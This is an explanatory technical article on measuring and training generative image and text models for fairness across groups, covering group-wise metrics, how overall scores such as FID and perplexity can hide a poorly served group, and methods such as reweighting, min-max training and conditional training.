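# Overall quality and worst-group quality when image and text generators are trained for fairness

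## What do overall quality and worst-group quality mean for a generator?

A generative model, or generator, is a program that produces new images or text resembling the examples in its training data. Developers usually judge its overall quality with a single score computed over many thousands of outputs. That score can be good even when the model does badly on part of the data. For example, a face generator might produce sharp, varied images of women but blurred, repetitive images of men. Researchers also compute the score for each group, where a group is any part of the data that shares an attribute, such as a gender, a skin tone, a language or an object class. The worst group is the one with the poorest score. Fairness-targeted training changes the training procedure to reduce the differences between groups. The usual worry is that this lowers quality overall or for the best-served group,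 but whether it does depends partly on what the scores measure.

### What a generator learns

The training examples are draws from a data distribution $P$, which gives high probability to things that occur often, such as ordinary faces or grammatical sentences, and almost none to static noise. The generator has its own distribution, $Q$, and every image or text it produces is a draw from $Q$. Training adjusts the generator so that $Q$ approximates $P$. A diffusion model learns to do this by removing noise from images step by step, and a language model by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one).

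To bring groups in, Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, assume a labelling rule that puts every possible image or text into exactly one group $a$. The data distribution is then a mixture:

$$P = \sum_a \pi_a^P P_a$$

Here $\pi_a^P$ is the share of group $a$ in the data and $P_a$ is the distribution within that group. $Q$ splits likewise into shares $\pi_a^Q$ and within-group distributions $Q_a$. So a generator can get the shares wrong, the within-group distributions wrong, or both. In FFHQ, a collection of face photographs common in this research, 44% of the faces are male. A generator that produces male faces 44% of the time has the right share, even if its distribution of male faces is wrong.

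### The metrics, and what each one misses

**f-divergences.** The theory of the subject mostly uses this family of distances between distributions. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Where $P$ and $Q$ cover the same ground,

$$D_f(P\|Q) = \int f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) q(x)\,dx,$$

with $p$ and $q$ the two probability densities; a further term charges for anything in $P$ that $Q$ never produces. If the densities agree everywhere, the ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Setting $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the best-known member, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

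$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

Suppose one kind of face makes up 10% of the photographs but 1% of the output. That kind contributes $0.10 \times \log 10 \approx 0.23$ to $D_{KL}(P\|Q)$. If the generator never draws it, the divergence is infinite. Junk adds much less to the divergence, because it matters only through the probability it takes away from real things. The reverse, $D_{KL}(Q\|P)$, penalizes junk heavily and omissions lightly. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) therefore treats the two directions as measures of coverage and fidelity.

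Nobody has the density $p$ of all human faces, and many generators do not give a usable $q$ either, so experimenters instead use scores that they can compute from samples.

**Perplexity.** For text the standard score is the exponential of the average loss per token on real text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of $k$ means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among $k$ equally likely tokens (*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026).

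The expected log-perplexity is the KL divergence per token plus the entropy of the text itself, which is how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect model. A group whose texts vary more will therefore have a higher perplexity even if the model fits their texts equally well. Averaging also hides high loss in small groups. If a minority language supplies 5% of the test tokens at an average loss of 4.0, against 2.0 for the rest, the group perplexities are about 55 and 7.4, but the overall perplexity is $\exp(2.1)$, about 8.2.

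Perplexity also depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so the less accurate of two models can score better. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show how averaging contributes to this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, where they asked models to copy strings of bits. They prove that, for a broad class of language models, if a model copies some endlessly extendable string with certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity on them shrinks to zero. They tested a long string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. The model gets the last bit wrong, but log-perplexity is averaged over thousands of tokens, so one error barely changes it.

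Some papers report generative perplexity, which *SOL* (2026) distinguishes from ordinary perplexity. It scores the generator's own outputs with a second, fixed language model, and poor text can easily score well. Franca and Tong built four untrained samplers that match or beat trained models on this measure while producing incoherent text. Among a handful of sample continuations in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the two with the lowest perplexities were one made of repetitions and one in very simple language. A generator that writes the same bland biography for every member of a group would also score well.

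**FID.** For images the usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. The recipe is to feed the real images (the reference set) and the generated ones through Inception-v3, a network built to classify photographs, and to keep the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer gives for each image. From these features one computes a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$), and then

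$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sqrt{\Sigma_g\Sigma_r}\big).$$

A lower score is better, and 0 means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The formula does not measure any other difference between them.

When groups are pooled, errors in one group can cancel errors in another. Suppose FID is computed on a single feature, background brightness. In the real photographs, men have dark backgrounds (mean −1) and women have bright ones (mean +1), with equal numbers of each and variance 1 within each group. A generator that swaps the backgrounds has the same pooled mean, 0, and the same pooled variance, 2, as the photographs. Its overall FID is therefore 0, while the FID of each group is 4. With 2,048 features, some of them correlated with gender, the covariance term would detect part of such a swap. An overall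 FID of exactly 0 is therefore unlikely in practice, but the errors may well cancel in part.

FID is not a measure of how good single images are, either. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, discuss a striking case with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Giving it more denoising steps raised its marks on ImageReward, a learned score for individual images, and yet worsened its FID against the COCO photo collection. They traced two thirds of the increase in FID to one direction in feature space, roughly the difference between cluttered scenes and simple compositions with one subject. The single number gave no hint of that. (FID has further faults as an estimate, among them its dependence on the number of samples.)

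**Precision and recall.** FID also lumps together two failures that most people would want to keep apart, unrealistic images and missing variety. Precision is the share of outputs that look like real data, and recall is the share of real data that the outputs cover. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, estimate both with nearest neighbours. Around each real image, in feature space, they draw a sphere that reaches to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour (they use $k=3$). Together the spheres stand in for the region where real images live, and a second set of spheres does the same for the generated images. With $\Phi_r$ and $\Phi_g$ for the real and generated feature vectors,

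$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi_g} h(\phi,\Phi_r),\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi_r} h(\phi,\Phi_g),$$

where $h(\phi,\Phi)$ is 1 if $\phi$ lies inside at least one sphere of the set $\Phi$ and 0 if not.

Results for single ImageNet classes suggest a problem with comparing FIDs between groups. The generator BigGAN had quite good FIDs on "Lemon" and "Broccoli" but very low recall. Lemons do not vary much, so a generator can miss most of their variation and still have a good FID. A lower FID for one group may therefore mean only that the group's real images are more alike.

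Precision and recall only measure whether a region is covered at all. Going by the exact definition, a generator that draws old men once in a million images therefore gets the same score for covering them as one that draws them at the right rate. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of such metrics on simple artificial tests, and every metric failed many of them. The nearest-neighbour pair above failed when the data contained an outlier. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these metrics may help to rank models but that none can tell whether a model is good in absolute terms. Comparing two groups does not fit neatly into either use, because each group has its own reference set.

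### Fair shares and equal quality

Most work on fair generation has looked at proportion fairness, which requires groups to appear among the outputs in chosen proportions. Vérine and colleagues distinguish two versions. Equalized generative odds requires all groups to have equal shares of the output, up to a tolerance $\delta$, so $|\pi_a^Q-\pi_{a'}^Q|\le\delta$ for every pair of groups. Matching generative odds requires each group's share of the output to match its share of the data, so $|\pi_a^Q-\pi_a^P|\le\delta$ for every group. The two can conflict. In a set of Wikipedia biographies that Vérine and colleagues use, about 25% of the subjects are women, so the first version requires 50% women and the second 25%.

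Recent papers often take the demographic target as given. *Debias Anything* (2026) measures fairness by how far the output's demographic shares are from uniform, and *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) by how close they are to whatever target someone has declared. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) reviews the existing families of fairness evaluation and finds that none alone justifies one target over another when the prompt doesn't specify demographics.

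Equal-quality fairness is a requirement on the contents of the groups. Vérine and colleagues' formal version, equalized generative treatment, holds with tolerance $\delta$ if, for all groups $a$ and $a'$,

$$\left|D_f(P_a\|Q_a)-D_f(P_{a'}\|Q_{a'})\right|\le\delta.$$

The condition requires the generator's version of each group to be about equally far from the real one. The tolerance $\delta$ is in the units of the chosen divergence, so a $\delta$ of 0.1 is strict if typical divergences are around 5 and has no effect if they are all below 0.1. Because the condition constrains only the gap between groups, a generator that outputs equally bad faces for every group satisfies it. The requirement can also keep the overall divergence from falling below some level.

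The choice of metric can decide which group counts as worst. When Vérine and colleagues had the language model LLaMA-3.2-Chat 3B write short biographies, men were the worst group by precision (53.06, against 78.43 for women), but women were the worst group by recall (72.34, against 87.40 for men).

### How a good overall score hides a badly served group

Vérine and colleagues built an example to show how much can go unnoticed. They generated faces with a pretrained diffusion model, filtered them to get the right shares of men and women, and then damaged the images in two ways. In the first set, they added mild noise to both groups and reduced variety by replacing 20% of the images in each group with mirror-image duplicates. In the second, they left the images of women unchanged, added strong noise to the images of men, and duplicated only images of men.

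| | Overall | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, precision | 79.06 | 73.96 | 71.88 |
| Set 2, precision | 77.12 | 66.53 | 95.85 |
| Set 1, recall | 60.02 | 47.96 | 45.01 |
| Set 2, recall | 60.31 | 1.52 | 91.22 |

Anyone reading only the overall column would call the two sets equivalent. In the second, the generated men cover 1.52% of the real ones.

In the first set, the overall recall of 60.02 is higher than the recall of either group. Under the exact definition this couldn't happen, because overall recall would be the average of the groups' recalls, weighted by share. It probably happens here because the estimate ignores group labels once the images are pooled, so a generated image of a woman can cover a real image of a man. Either way, the overall score and the group scores have to be computed separately, because neither can be worked out from the other.

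The damage in this example was deliberate, so it shows what the overall metrics miss, not how real generators behave. The accompanying theorem is more general and applies to any data distribution with equal group shares and any f-divergence with continuous $f$. For any overall divergence $\epsilon$ within the range that $f$ allows, and any gap $\gamma$ smaller than $\epsilon$, there is a model with exactly that overall divergence and exactly the right group shares that is worse on one group than on every other group by at least $\gamma$.

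The proof rests on a fact that is useful in its own right. When the shares match, the overall divergence is the share-weighted average of the group divergences:

$$D_f(P\|Q)=\sum_a \pi_a^P\, D_f(P_a\|Q_a)$$

An average can stay the same while the values in it change. With two groups, raising one group's divergence to $\epsilon+\gamma/2$ and lowering the other's to $\epsilon-\gamma/2$ leaves the average at $\epsilon$. In a toy case with bell curves, Vérine and colleagues found models that all had an overall divergence of 1 and perfect group shares. One had nearly identical group divergences, while others had 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

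Their statement that a model can be "arbitrarily worse" on one group goes a little too far if the overall score is held fixed. Divergences are never negative, so by the same averaging rule no group's divergence can exceed $\epsilon/\pi_a^P$. This limit is twice the overall divergence for a group that makes up half the data, and a hundred times the overall divergence for a group with a 1% share. A good overall score therefore gives large groups some protection but small groups very little. The theorem also allows any model, so it does not show that ordinary training produces one that is much worse on one group.

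Measurements on real generators suggest that milder versions are common. When Vérine and colleagues conditioned a face generator on gender and sampled men and women equally, recall was 90.9 for men and 81.2 for women. Across all their image and text experiments, errors in the group shares were almost uncorrelated with gaps in precision or recall. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares three commercial-grade generators. One of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, produced a diverse range of skin tones, but its faces resembled one another more than the other two models' faces did. In all three models, images of darker-skinned people were more alike within their group than images of lighter-skinned people were. The test compares generated faces only with each other, so some of the difference could come from the face-recognition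 features rather than the generators.

### Three ways to close a gap

Suppose someone measures a generator's FID for each group, finds that the best group has 4 and the worst has 8, and trains the generator to narrow the gap.

- If the scores become 4 and 6, the worst group has gained and nobody has lost. Economists call this a Pareto improvement.
- If they become 5 and 6, it is a trade between groups. One has gained and the other has paid.
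- If they become 7 and 8, it is levelling down. The best group has lost and the worst group has gained nothing.

The gap shrinks from 4 to 2 in the Pareto improvement and to 1 in the other two cases, so ranking them by gap alone would put the Pareto improvement last. The overall score only partly separates the cases. For an f-divergence with matched shares, the averaging rule guarantees that a Pareto improvement lowers the overall divergence and that levelling down raises it. A trade can raise or lower it, depending on the sizes of the groups and of the changes.

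In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) applied the levelling-down objection, long familiar from philosophical arguments about equality, to machine learning. They wrote about systems that make decisions, such as cancer screening, and found that methods which enforce equality between groups often do so by making results worse for the better-served group. They were concerned with losses that have no causal link to anyone else's gain, which makes a trade harder to distinguish from levelling down than the list suggests. Suppose the best group's score goes from 4 to 6 and the worst group's from 8 to 7, where lower is better. The worst group's one-point gain may have required the best group's whole two-point loss, or only half of it. Comparing the scores before and after can't show which. Showing that some of the loss was unnecessary would take another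 model that gets the worst group to 7 while keeping the best at 5.

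## How does training for weaker groups move errors between groups?

A generator rarely has separate parts for separate groups. One set of parameters, $\theta$, produces both men and women, or both English and Yorùbá, so a change that improves one group also alters the others. Training makes such changes in many small steps. At each step the program measures the loss $\ell_a$ of each group $a$ on a batch of examples and works out its gradient $\nabla\ell_a$, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Then it moves the parameters the other way:

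$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda \sum_a w_a \nabla \ell_a(\theta)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size and $w_a$ is the weight of group $a$. In ordinary training, a group's weight is its share of the data. Some fairness-targeted methods change the weights, and others change how the groups share parameters.

Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021), in *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, use a standard approximation for what a small step does to any one group $i$:

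$$\Delta \ell_i \approx -\lambda \sum_j w_j\, \nabla\ell_i \cdot \nabla\ell_j$$

Training on group $j$ lowers the loss of group $i$ when the product $\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j$ is positive, meaning the two gradients point roughly the same way, and raises it when the product is negative.

Suppose group A supplies 80% of the data and group B 20%, and both gradients have length 1. If their dot product is 0.5, an ordinary training step of size $\lambda$ lowers A's loss by $0.9\lambda$ and B's by $0.6\lambda$. If it is −0.5, A's loss falls by $0.7\lambda$ but B's rises by $0.2\lambda$, so training on the average loss makes the model worse for the smaller group. Weighting the groups equally would lower both losses, by $0.75\lambda$ each in the first case and $0.25\lambda$ each in the second, but A's loss would fall more slowly than in ordinary training.

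Slower progress does not necessarily mean a worse final result. Training settles where the weighted gradients add up to zero. With two groups, either both gradients are zero and the group weights no longer matter, or the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and any further small step that helps B hurts A. The first case is more likely when the model has plenty of capacity for both groups.

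### Reweighting

The simplest method multiplies the loss of every example by a fixed factor for its group. Vérine and colleagues trace its use in fair generation to Choi and colleagues' *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2020). The factor is the share that the group should have divided by the share it does have:

$$r_a = \frac{\pi_a^{\text{target}}}{\pi_a^{\text{train}}}$$

If there are 800 samples of group A and 200 of group B, we can give the groups equal influence by weighting each A sample by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each B sample by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. Each group then counts as 500 samples.

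The price is noise. A few heavily weighted samples now decide half of the average, and chance differences among them matter more. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800\times 0.625^2 + 200\times 2.5^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}562.5} = 640$$

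So 1,000 samples carry as much information as 640 would, if losses vary about equally in both groups. For two groups with equal influence, the formula reduces to $4n_An_B/(n_A+n_B)$, which is about 40 for 990 samples of one group and 10 of the other.

The figure of 640 applies to the average over both groups. Group B has 200 distinct samples both before and after reweighting. Reweighting increases the influence of B's gradients on the shared parameters and reduces that of A's. This helps B if the model had not yet learned patterns present in those 200 samples. Once it has learned them, the extra weight pushes it to fit accidental features of individual samples and eventually to memorise the samples themselves.

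In medical data, sampling rare groups as often as common ones can mean repeating a few images many times. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained generators on 62,094 chest X-rays. The rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 images, from 26 to 48 patients. Their ordinary schedule went through the whole collection about 46 times. If they had instead sampled all 32 combinations equally often, the model would have trained on each image in a 47-image group roughly 1,900 times.

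A generator that memorises can have an excellent training loss on the scarce group while producing near-copies of a few dozen patients. Ibrahim and colleagues check for this by finding the real image nearest to each generated one. The generated image passes if it is at least as far from that real image as the real image is from its own nearest real neighbour. At least 76% of images passed for each of their three generators, none of which used equal sampling. They treat the check as a diagnostic, not as proof that nothing was memorised. They also point out that no factor helps a group that is missing from the data.

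If the generator does not take the group as an input, reweighting also changes how often it produces each group. Minimising the weighted loss fits the generator to a different mixture, here one with equal shares, so the output shares shift toward 50/50. This shift was the main purpose of the method, which belongs to proportion fairness. The method does not guarantee quality within the groups, and Vérine and colleagues note that it can even widen quality gaps.

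Developers of multilingual models use a milder version, in which a language's total weight is proportional to $|D_i|^{\alpha}$, where $|D_i|$ is the amount of data in language $i$. An $\alpha$ of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and an $\alpha$ of 0 gives all languages equal weight. In the corpus that Michel and colleagues used, English has 55 times as much data as Yorùbá. With the common choice $\alpha=0.3$, English gets about 3.3 times Yorùbá's total weight, so each Yorùbá token counts about 17 times as much as an English one.

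### Min-max training

Fixed factors depend on how large the groups are, not on how well the model is doing on them. A small group may be easy, and a large one hard. To aim at equal quality more directly, one could add a penalty for the gap itself to the training objective:

$$D_f(P\|Q) + \kappa \sum_{a,a'} \left|D_f(P_a\|Q_a) - D_f(P_{a'}\|Q_{a'})\right|$$

Vérine and colleagues consider penalizing the difference between the groups' divergences but reject it as impractical. Training methods usually have a stand-in for the divergence that they can reliably push down or one that they can push up, but not both, and reducing a difference requires both. The penalty can also reward levelling down. For two groups of equal size, with B the worse, the objective equals $(\tfrac12-2\kappa)D_A + (\tfrac12+2\kappa)D_B$. If $\kappa$ is above ¼, the coefficient of $D_A$ is negative, so the objective improves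 when the better group gets worse.

Min-max training avoids this by minimising only the largest group loss. In the version that Vérine and colleagues use for text, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples with group labels and compute the average loss $\ell_a$ of each group in it.
2. Update a running average for every group, $L_a \leftarrow 0.9\,L_a + 0.1\,\ell_a$.
3. Pick the group $a^\star$ with the largest running average.
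4. Take a gradient step on the current loss of that group alone, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda\nabla\ell_{a^\star}$. (They use optimizers that also rescale the step.)

The running average keeps one odd batch from changing which group the algorithm trains on. Suppose the average is 1.00 for men and 1.05 for women, and the next batch gives 1.40 for men and 1.05 for women. The average for men rises only to 1.04, so the algorithm keeps training on women. The averaging doesn't steady the gradient, which still comes from the current batch. In the biography experiments a batch held 64 texts, so a training step for women used the about 16 texts that were about women.

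Diffusion models need one more refinement. They learn to remove noise at many levels $\sigma$, from a faint grain to almost pure static, and different groups can have the larger loss at different levels. Vérine and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average $L_{a,\sigma}$ for each group and level, and choose the worst group separately at each level:

$$a^\star(\sigma) = \arg\max_a L_{a,\sigma}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda\,\nabla \sum_\sigma \ell_{a^\star(\sigma),\sigma}$$

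If the group to train on is chosen separately at each noise level, a single step may train on men at some levels and women at others. Poor denoising may make images unrealistic at one level and reduce their variety at another, which is a reason not to average over levels before choosing the group.

Each step uses only the worst group's gradient, so the better-served group's loss changes by about $-\lambda\,\nabla\ell_{\text{best}}\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{worst}}$. The better-served group still improves if the product of the two gradients is positive, but if the product is negative, it gets worse until it becomes the worst group and the algorithm trains on that group instead.

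### Where min-max training gets stuck

Min-max training works poorly when the worst group has little room to improve. A language model's loss on a language cannot fall below that language's entropy. Suppose language A has an entropy of 3.0 and a current loss of 3.05, while B has an entropy of 2.0 and a current loss of 2.9. Min-max training will keep prioritizing A, where the loss can fall by at most 0.05, and neglect B, where it could fall by 0.9. Denoising loss also has a floor, because a heavily noised image is compatible with many clean ones.

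One remedy is to subtract a baseline from each loss before comparing them. Michel and colleagues tried this by training a separate model on every language and using its loss as an estimate of the entropy, which required 39 extra models in their experiment. But a model that has seen only a little Yorùbá will have a high loss because it lacks data, and the subtraction treats all of that loss as unavoidable. The correction could therefore hide the shortfall that the training is meant to fix.

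Michel and colleagues show this stalling in a toy problem where the model and each task are points in the plane. The model's loss on a task is its squared distance to that task's point. Most tasks lie close together around $(-1,0)$. One outlier sits at $(1,0)$, and the model cannot get closer to it than 1.25. Training on the average loss left the model near the cluster, with a high loss on the outlier. Min-max training moved the model toward the outlier until it stopped at the 1.25 limit.

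Stopping there can leave one task with a higher loss than necessary. At $(0,\,0.75)$, on the edge of the circle, the loss is about 1.56 both for the outlier and for a task at $(-1,0)$. The gap is zero, and the outlier's loss is as low as it can go. Moving along the edge to $(-0.25,\,0)$ would cut the other task's loss to about 0.56 and leave the outlier's unchanged. This would be a Pareto improvement, but min-max training doesn't favor it because the largest loss stays the same.

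### Predicting the effect of a step

Min-max training can also go back and forth between groups. Say that A has a loss of 2.00 and B of 1.99, that both gradients have length 1, that their product is −0.5, and that $\lambda$ is 0.1. The approximation from the start of the section then gives these losses after one step:

| | Now | After a step on A | After a step on B | After a step on 53% A, 47% B |
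|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.05 | 1.97 |
| Loss of B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.97 |

Min-max training trains on the group with the higher loss, which is currently group A at 2.00. This step lowers A's loss but raises group B's to 2.04, so the largest loss increases. The next step therefore trains on B, which raises A's loss again. Training on a mixture of the two groups lowers both losses at once.

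Lookahead-DRO, the method that Michel and colleagues propose, finds such mixtures. (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimization, the field that min-max training comes from.) It first fills in a table like the middle columns above for all groups:

$$L_{ij} = \ell_i - \lambda\,\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j$$

Each entry $L_{ij}$ predicts the loss of group $i$ after a step on group $j$. The method then chooses the weights $w$ that minimize the largest predicted loss, $\min_w \max_i \sum_j L_{ij}w_j$. If several sets of weights tie, it uses the most even one.

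The rule for ties lets the method keep improving other groups when the worst group can no longer improve. Once the worst group has converged, its gradient is zero, so its predicted loss is the same for any set of weights. As long as the remaining groups do not conflict strongly, all sets of weights tie and the method weights every group equally. In the toy problem, it reached the best possible loss for the outlier and a lower loss on the other tasks than min-max training did. If the groups do not interact at all, the method reduces to plain min-max training when the steps are small. If all the gradients are identical, it gives every group the same weight.

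The table is noisy because its entries come from small batches, and small errors in it can flip the solution. Michel and colleagues therefore adjust the weights gradually. They also recompute the gradient products only every 100 or 1,000 steps, because computing them requires holding one full gradient per group in memory. The forecast is reliable only for a short step, so a conflict that builds up slowly may not show up in it.

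On a classification problem made from the CIFAR-100 photo collection, with a small network and 20 tasks, the method reached about the same worst-task accuracy as min-max training, without the drop in average accuracy. The differences between the methods shrank as the network got larger. This fits the earlier point about capacity, though results from a classifier may not carry over to a generator.

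### Weights that change during training

Between fixed factors and min-max training lie methods that shift weight gradually toward groups with high losses. A common rule, which Michel and colleagues also used to run their min-max baseline, multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss and then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

$$w_a \leftarrow \frac{w_a\, e^{\eta \ell_a}}{\sum_b w_b\, e^{\eta \ell_b}}$$

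The rate $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. If two groups start at equal weight with losses of 1.05 and 1.00, and the difference persists, the worse group has 73% of the weight after 2,000 steps at $\eta=0.01$. The better group still contributes during those steps, which harms its quality less than switching its weight to zero would. But if the difference persists because the worse group has a higher loss floor, its weight keeps rising toward 100%, and the method eventually stalls as min-max training does.

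For medical images, *FairDiffusion* (Luo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Fair Bayesian Perturbation. Ibrahim and colleagues, who used it as a baseline, describe it as adaptive weighting of the diffusion loss across demographic groups. Ecosyste.ms' index page for the code, *fairdiffusion*, lists two settings, a time window of 30 and an exploitation rate of 0.95. Their names suggest a search that mostly relies on what has worked over recent steps and occasionally tries something else, but they are weak evidence of how the procedure treats any particular group. *Evaluating and mitigating bias in AI-based medical text generation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to text, using an algorithm that selectively optimises for underserved groups.

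### Giving the model the group as an input

Conditional training leaves the weights alone and gives the model the group label. For a diffusion model the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(\sigma)\,\|F_\theta(x_\sigma, a, \sigma) - x\|^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $x_\sigma$ is its noised version, $F_\theta$ is the network's guess at the clean image and $c(\sigma)$ is a preset weight for the noise level. The only new ingredient is $a$. For language models, Vérine and colleagues simply add a sentence to the prompt that asks for a biography of a male or a female person.

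The group label matters most when the image is very noisy. Without it, the best guess at the clean image is a blend of the best guesses for each group, weighted by how probable each group is given what is visible. When the image is almost pure noise, it shows almost nothing about the group, so with an 80/20 split the blend is about 80% majority. This is correct for sampling from the whole population, but the network has to determine the group while it generates, which the label makes unnecessary. The label also lets users set the shares exactly, by requesting as many images of each group as they want.

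The group label does not correct the imbalance in the gradients. In Vérine and colleagues' models, it adds only a few parameters, and the groups share all the others. Most of the updates therefore still come from the majority's samples, and the model learns whatever is specific to the minority's label from the minority's samples alone.

That last limitation gets worse when groups are combinations of attributes. A model would have to learn a label for "Asian woman over 80" from a few dozen X-rays. CompDiff, the system of Ibrahim and colleagues, encodes age, sex and race separately, with age as a continuous number and sex and race as categories. Small networks then combine the attributes in pairs and then all together. This produces one token (here, a list of 1,024 numbers) for each attribute and a fourth for the combination. The image network takes these four tokens as input along with the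 77 tokens of the text prompt. Because X-rays from all elderly patients help train the age token and those from all women help train the sex token, the model can represent a rare combination using what it learned about each attribute from larger groups.

The training objective has to make sure that the tokens really carry this information:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + 0.005\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

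The first term is the ordinary denoising loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ comes from small models that predict age, sex and race from the tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$ keeps the combined representation close to the sum of its parts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the random component of the fourth token close to a standard normal distribution.

Ibrahim and colleagues removed pieces of the system to see which ones mattered. They let a classifier guess the patient's sex from each generated X-ray and compared the guess with the request:

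| How demographics reach the model | Overall FID | Sex accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In the text prompt | 94.5 | 0.99 |
| Not at all | 70.9 | 0.52 |
| Age in the prompt, sex and race in separate encoders | 75.5 | 0.99 |
| The same without the auxiliary predictors | 80.3 | 0.51 |
| One fused demographic embedding, with auxiliary training | 80.6 | 0.50 |

Leaving demographics out of the prompt gave the best overall FID, but the generator ignored the requested sex. A developer who looked only at overall FID would have chosen that version. Including demographics in the prompt restored control but made FID much worse. Almost no prompts were long enough to be cut off, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that clinical and demographic information probably competed within the text representation. Separate encoders prevented most of the worsening in FID. The improvement depended on separate encoding and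 a separate training signal for each attribute. The pairwise scheme for combining attributes was not essential, since an unstructured network of the same size did about as well.

The method can still fail a rare group, because it assumes that a combination of traits looks roughly like what the model has learned about each trait separately. If a disease looks different in elderly Asian women than in elderly patients, Asian patients and women generally, the model has few or no examples from which to learn the difference. It would then produce a plausible image that shows the disease incorrectly for that group.

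### When groups share features

CompDiff depends on applying what a model learns from common groups to rare ones. Some of this transfer is clearly useful. A model that has learned from thousands of photographs how light falls on a cheek doesn't need to learn it again for each group, and training on one language can similarly improve results in a related one. In these cases, the product of the two groups' gradients is positive.

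Borrowing from common classes can also introduce errors. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion models trained on collections where some classes are much rarer than others, and found that samples of the rare classes often mixed their own features with those of common classes. To find out why, the researchers examined the bottleneck, the narrow middle layer of the denoising network, whose values earlier research had linked to the meaning of an image. In one collection, airplanes outnumbered trucks 100 to 1. When they projected the bottleneck values onto two dimensions, the values for trucks overlapped heavily with those for the common classes. The overlap was much milder in a model trained on equal numbers of every class.

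The pictures alone are not strong evidence. The projection method, t-SNE, can distort distances. The balanced collection also had many more trucks as well as better proportions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few trucks from the effect of having a hundred times more airplanes. However, Rodriguez and colleagues report that scarcity only partly explains the overlap and that relative imbalance contributes significantly. They attribute this to common classes dominating the parameter updates. If they are right, doubling the data for every class would reduce the scarcity but not the imbalance, and adding data only for well-served groups could harm the others.

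Their remedy, CORAL, adds a contrastive loss to the ordinary one. A small extra layer turns the bottleneck values of each image $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of length 1, and the added term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{s\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_s/\tau)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch from the same class, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar images from dissimilar ones. The term is small when the representations of images in the same class point in similar directions, away from those of other classes. CORAL gives this term the most weight at low noise, where the class is easiest to recognise.

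The term can pull members of a class together only if the batch contains at least two of them. With the exponential decline in class sizes that Rodriguez and colleagues used, trucks make up about 0.4% of the images. Only about one in ten random batches of 128 would contain two or more trucks. For the rarest class, the term would therefore work mainly by pushing other classes away from it.

Separating groups may also make it harder to learn the features they share. Trucks and cars both have wheels, so a model that keeps them strictly apart may have to learn wheels twice, the second time from very few trucks. CORAL acts on only one layer, so the rest of the network can still share features between groups. Whether more or less sharing would help a given group depends on which features it has in common with the others, which can't be determined from the group's size or current loss.

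### Why equal losses need not give equal samples

All of the weighting methods above rely on the training loss, but people who use a generator care about its samples, and a group's loss can be a poor guide to the quality of its samples. The lowest achievable loss differs between groups, so when two groups have equal losses, one may be near its best and the other far from it. If the model has memorised a group's training examples, its loss on them is low even if its new samples for that group are poor. The loss is also an average over noise levels or tokens, so two groups can have the same average loss but different mistakes, some of which harm the samples more than others.

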